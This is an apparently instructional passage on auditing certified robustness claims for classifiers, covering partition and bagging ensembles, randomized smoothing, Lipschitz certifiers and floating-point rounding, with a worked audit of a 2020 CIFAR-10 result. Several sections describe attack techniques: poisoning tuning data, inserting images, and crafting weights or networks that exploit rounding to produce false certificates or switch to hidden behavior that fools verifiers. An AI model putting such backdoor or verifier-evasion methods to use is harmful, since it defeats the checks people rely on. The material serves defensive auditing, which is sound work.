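| 3 | Find out which data the team used to choose its settings | The attacker can influence the settings | Tuning logs refer to the suspect data |
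| 4 | Train twice on the same data, the second time in shuffled order | Training is not reproducible | The two runs give different weights |
| 5 | Remove one example and retrain a partition ensemble | One example reaches several base classifiers | More than one set of weights changes |
| 6 | Attack certified inputs on the deployed system | Bugs and rounding errors | A change within the radius alters the answer |
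| 7 | Count the statistical tests behind the certificates | The failure probability is too low | There are more tests than the stated error allows for |
| 8 | Recompute certified accuracy over the whole test set | Abstentions inflate the score | The denominator is smaller than the test set |
| 9 | Ask whether the attacker's budget is per input or shared | A collective guarantee passes for an individual one | The report cannot name the protected inputs |

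### Matching the certificate to the attack

An evasion radius applies to one trained model and doesn't cover changes to its training data. Mehra and colleagues showed that poisoned data can also shrink the radius.

A certificate against label flips can be just as misleading if the attacker can add data. Levine and Feizi's label-flip ensemble has a median certificate of 392 flips on CIFAR-10 when the training set is split into 1,000 parts, but it guarantees nothing against one inserted image. All 1,000 classifiers use features learned from the full set of images, so the new image could affect every one of them. The method also sorts the images and assigns them to the parts in turn, so an image inserted near the front of the order would move almost every later image to a different part.

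Separate certificates against two kinds of tampering do not certify a model against both at once. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, defending against an attacker who can change both labels and links requires dividing both among several classifiers. Each classifier then trains on so little data that the number of parts can hardly exceed ten, and almost no usable certified accuracy remains against even one poisoned label or link.

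A "certified" defense may limit only the average error, without guaranteeing the prediction for any particular image. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* reports that, with an idealized outlier filter, none of the attacks considered could push the test error above 4% on two image datasets, even with 30% poisoned data added. This result assumes that the training and test data are alike and that filtering barely changes the clean data.

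### Finding what the proof assumes to be clean

The most common hidden assumption is that nobody has poisoned the pretrained features. Jia and colleagues improved their CIFAR-10 certificates with a network pretrained on ImageNet, and state that they assume nobody poisoned that network. *PoisonedEncoder* (2022) describes attacks on the unlabeled data that such networks learn from. If one of these attacks succeeds, every base classifier receives the same corrupted features, so even a large majority vote offers no protection.

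Removing one training example and retraining can reveal shared preprocessing in a partition ensemble. If the ensemble is correct, the weights of exactly one classifier change. This test would have caught the error that Levine and Feizi found in the training code they adopted, which computed normalization constants from the whole training set. It cannot detect a poisoned pretrained network, because removing the example doesn't change that network.

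The partition theorem also requires the learning algorithm, the hash function and the number of parts to be fixed in advance. Suppose a team chooses between two learning rates using 10,000 validation examples from the suspect data. The first rate gives 8,412 correct predictions and the second gives 8,409. An attacker can reverse the ranking by relabeling two examples, because each new label can lower the first score by one and raise the second by one. All the classifiers then train with a different learning rate, so even a certificate for nine changes does not cover this two-label attack.

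A team can avoid this by choosing its settings on data the attacker cannot reach. It can also set each classifier's learning rate by a deterministic procedure that uses only that classifier's part of the data. This procedure is then part of the learning algorithm, so the theorem covers it.

Some defenses start from a set of supposedly verified examples. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, argues that these sets are likely to be contaminated at the sizes the defenses assume. If 0.1% of a dataset is poisoned, a random sample of 100 examples has a 9.5% chance of containing poison, and a sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance. Selecting examples automatically is not a safe substitute for inspecting them. The paper cites a test of five criteria for selecting clean CIFAR-10 images, in which none was precise enough and several did worse than random selection under at least one attack.

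### Testing the code and the arithmetic

A partition certificate assumes that an unchanged part of the data always produces the same classifier. Sorting the examples and fixing the random seed may not be enough. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that computers round after each operation, so the order of a sum can affect its result. In one common number format, with results rounded down, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 from left to right but 1 if the subtraction comes first. Parallel hardware can change the order from run to run. Training twice on the same part can show whether the classifier changes, and many machine learning libraries have slower deterministic modes that prevent this.

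Certifiers for trained models can contain ordinary bugs. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, examined published code for Lipschitz-bounded networks. In an MNIST network with no robust training, they repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next. This left the network's answers essentially unchanged but made the code compute a Lipschitz constant that was far too small. The certifier then reported 98.42% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 1.58, but they found successful attacks within that radius on 8,682 of the 10,000 test digits.

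Certified accuracy was close to the network's ordinary accuracy of 98.45%, at a large radius and without robust training. That is a sign of a faulty certifier, so an auditor could have become suspicious before running any attack. A second bug in the same code certified any input for which all the classes had equal scores, so ties are also worth testing.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement and proved its code correct with a program verifier. The proof still assumes that the neural network computes with exact numbers, but real networks round. Murray (2026) measured the effect of rounding in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. For three ordinary networks using 32-bit numbers, he found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less, and his search found none for any test image at the radii people normally use. With 16-bit numbers,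 false certificates occurred at radii of up to about 0.009.

The result changes if an attacker supplies the weights. Murray added one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and made the output layer subtract its effect. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, but on a computer the huge intermediate numbers cause large rounding errors. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 digits at a radius of 0.3. Murray disproved 24 of those certificates. The same method produced at least 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10. His own certifier also bounds the rounding errors, rejects all these false certificates, and takes milliseconds per input.

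Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and switch to a hidden behavior in a chosen environment. These networks misled every verifier the researchers tested. Rounding is therefore a serious concern for a model downloaded from an untrusted source, but a minor one for a 32-bit model that the defender trained. In both cases, an auditor should attack the model while it runs on the software and hardware used in deployment. One successful attack within the certified radius disproves a deterministic certificate, but failed attacks do not prove it correct.

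Randomized smoothing certificates take more care to check because the deployed classifier only estimates the ideal vote by sampling. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) points out that a changed answer may be due to sampling error. An auditor who tries thousands of altered images will eventually see the wrong label win a small sample by chance. To disprove the certificate, the auditor needs enough fresh samples at the altered image to show with high confidence that another label wins the ideal vote there.

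### Counting errors, abstentions and budgets

The auditor should check whether the stated failure probability applies to a whole test set, as in Jia and colleagues' work, or to each input, as in Cohen and colleagues' work. A method that computes a confidence bound for every class must also divide the allowed error among the classes, as *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) does. Dividing an allowed error of 0.1% equally among 1,000 classes gives each bound a failure probability of at most one in a million.

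Repeated attempts also raise the chance of a false certificate above the allowed error. Suppose an engineer draws 100,000 noisy copies, gets no certificate, and tries again with fresh copies until they get one. After ten attempts, that chance could be almost 1% instead of 0.1%. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proposes confidence sequences, which give bounds that hold simultaneously for every sample size, so the certifier can stop sampling at any time.

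Abstentions should count as failures in certified accuracy. If a system abstains on 400 of 1,000 inputs and gives certified correct answers on 570 of the rest, its certified accuracy is 57%. A report that divides by only the 600 answered inputs would show 95%.

For poisoning, the auditor also needs to know whether a guarantee is separate or collective, because a collective guarantee does not identify which predictions survive. The auditor should also check whether the stated number is the largest safe budget, as in Levine and Feizi's certificates, or the smallest budget at which an attack might succeed, as in Ghitu and Wicker's language-model certificates.

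### When the data may already be poisoned

A defender often has a dataset D′ that may be poisoned and no clean copy D to compare it with. A partition certificate computed on D′ is still useful, because undoing an attack takes as many insertions and deletions as carrying it out.

If the certificate for the poisoned training set D′ is 9 and the attacker made at most nine changes, then A(D′, x) = A(D, x), so the clean data D would have given the same answer. This holds even if nobody finds the poisoned examples. The certificate also covers up to nine further changes to D′, because it applies to every training set within nine changes of D′.

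A large certificate is not evidence that the training data is clean. Suppose 50 classifiers, each trained on a separate part of the data, would all have recognized a stop sign if the data were clean. An attacker inserts 40 images, one in each of 40 parts, and the classifiers trained on those parts now answer "speed limit". The wrong answer wins the vote 40 to 10, which gives it a certificate of 15 if it also wins ties. The certificate is valid, since 15 more changes could not alter the answer, but the attacker had already made 40. The limit on past poisoning has to come from other evidence, such as records of who supplied the data.

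When a budget covers only insertions or only deletions, the direction of the change matters. Undoing suspected insertions means deleting examples, which is why Drews and colleagues certify against removals. In the earlier bagging example with 60,000 digits and a vote gap of 0.9, the certificate covered 4,432 deletions or 1,297 insertions. A defender who suspects past insertions can therefore use the limit of 4,432, while one who suspects past deletions has to use 1,297, because undoing deletions means inserting examples.

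An evasion certificate has no such use, because it compares answers from a single trained network.

### Auditing the 2020 partition result on CIFAR-10

Levine and Feizi divided the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 into 50 parts of about 1,000 and trained a network on each. Training took 1.49 minutes per network, or about 75 minutes in total on one GPU. The networks classified 56.39% of test images correctly on average, and the ensemble classified 70.16% correctly. The median certificate covered 9 inserted or deleted training images.

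The certified radius of 9 counts images inserted into or deleted from the training set. Altering an image counts as one deletion and one insertion, so the certificate covers only four altered images out of 50,000, or 0.008% of the training set. It covers nine flipped labels, because the hash that assigns each image to a part of the training set uses only the pixels. A relabeled image therefore stays in the same part and can change only the vote of the model trained on that part.

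When the networks vote 34 to 16 on a test image, the limit is four altered training images. Four can reach eight networks and reduce the vote to 26 to 24, which leaves the answer unchanged. Five could reach ten networks and reverse the vote to 24 to 26.

A median certificate of nine changes means that at least 5,000 of the 10,000 test images are correctly classified and certified against nine changes. The ensemble classifies 7,016 images correctly, so up to 2,016 correct answers have smaller certificates. The other 2,984 answers are wrong even without an attack.

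The remaining checks reveal few problems. The networks were trained from scratch, so the result does not depend on pretrained features or trusted unlabeled images. The preprocessing and training procedure meet the proof's conditions, though an auditor would still want to retrain a few parts to confirm that the weights match. The certificate involves no sampling or abstentions, and the attacker's budget applies to each test image separately.

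Besides 50 parts, Levine and Feizi tried 250, which lowered the median to 5, and 1,000, which lowered ordinary accuracy to 44.52%, so no median exists. Comparing these settings is harmless on a public benchmark, but a team that chose the number of parts this way on suspect data would break the theorem's condition that the number is fixed in advance.

The result is therefore sound, but the protection is small. A contractor who supplied 0.1% of the images would control 50 of them, more than ten times the number the median certificate covers.

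Later certificates are larger, but they often count different changes or trust more data.

| Result on CIFAR-10 | Certificate | Images included | Data or model trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partitioning, 50 networks (2020) | Median of 9 insertions or deletions | All | None beyond the fixed training procedure |
| Boosted partitioning with run-off, 1,600 networks (2023) | Median between 10 and 19 insertions or deletions | All | None beyond the fixed training procedure |
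| Bagging with CLIP, 1,000 classifiers (2022) | Average of 359 alterations, insertions or deletions | Correctly classified | CLIP and its 400 million captioned images |
| Label-flip partitioning, 1,000 parts (2020) | Median of 392 flips | All | All training images |
| EnsembleCert, 10 parts (2026) | Median of 219 flips | Correctly classified | All training images, and the infinite-width model |

The closest comparison is with boosted partitioning, which at most roughly doubles the median and requires 32 times as many networks.

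Mohgaonkar and colleagues measured EnsembleCert's 26.5% improvement by comparing 10 parts with 1,000 parts of the same type of learner, not with Levine and Feizi's 1,000-part ensemble. The two papers also define the median differently. If the 2020 median counted only correctly classified images, it would rise from 9 to somewhere between 10 and 20, because it would be the point where certified accuracy falls to 35% instead of 50%.

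### Choosing a certificate

The costs below come from particular experiments and indicate only the scale of the work.

| Attack | Suitable certificate | Unit | Cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small change to an input, large model | Randomized smoothing | L2 radius | 110 seconds per ImageNet image in 2019 | Clean training data |
| Small change to an input, fast answer needed | Lipschitz-bounded network | L2 radius | Milliseconds per input for small networks | Clean training data and a bound on rounding errors |
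| A few pixels replaced | Randomized ablation | Pixels | Many runs per image | Clean training data |
| Examples inserted or deleted | Partition ensemble | Symmetric difference | 75 minutes to train 50 CIFAR-10 networks | Reproducible training with settings fixed in advance |
| Examples altered | Bagging | Altered examples | Training 1,000 models | The attacker cannot predict the random draws |
| Labels flipped | Label-flip partition ensemble | Flipped labels | 5.5 hours for 1,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers, plus feature training | Trustworthy images |
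| Many examples changed slightly | Interval bounds on training | Number of examples and size of change | Usually less than twice ordinary training | Clipped gradients, fixed order and settings |
| Examples possibly added to a small table | Decision-tree analysis | Removed examples | 90 seconds for one MNIST digit and 192 suspect examples | A shallow tree |
| Poisoned data plus a trigger | PECAN | Symmetric difference and input radius | An ensemble, plus an evasion certificate per member for each input | The trigger stays within the radius |
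| Poisoned fine-tuning data for a language model | Targeted Partition Aggregation | Symmetric difference | 150 seconds per answer with 500 models on one GPU | Clean base model and prompt |
| Malicious retrieved passages | RobustRAG | Inserted passages | 1.2 to 3.7 times the usual answering time | Several clean passages contain the answer |
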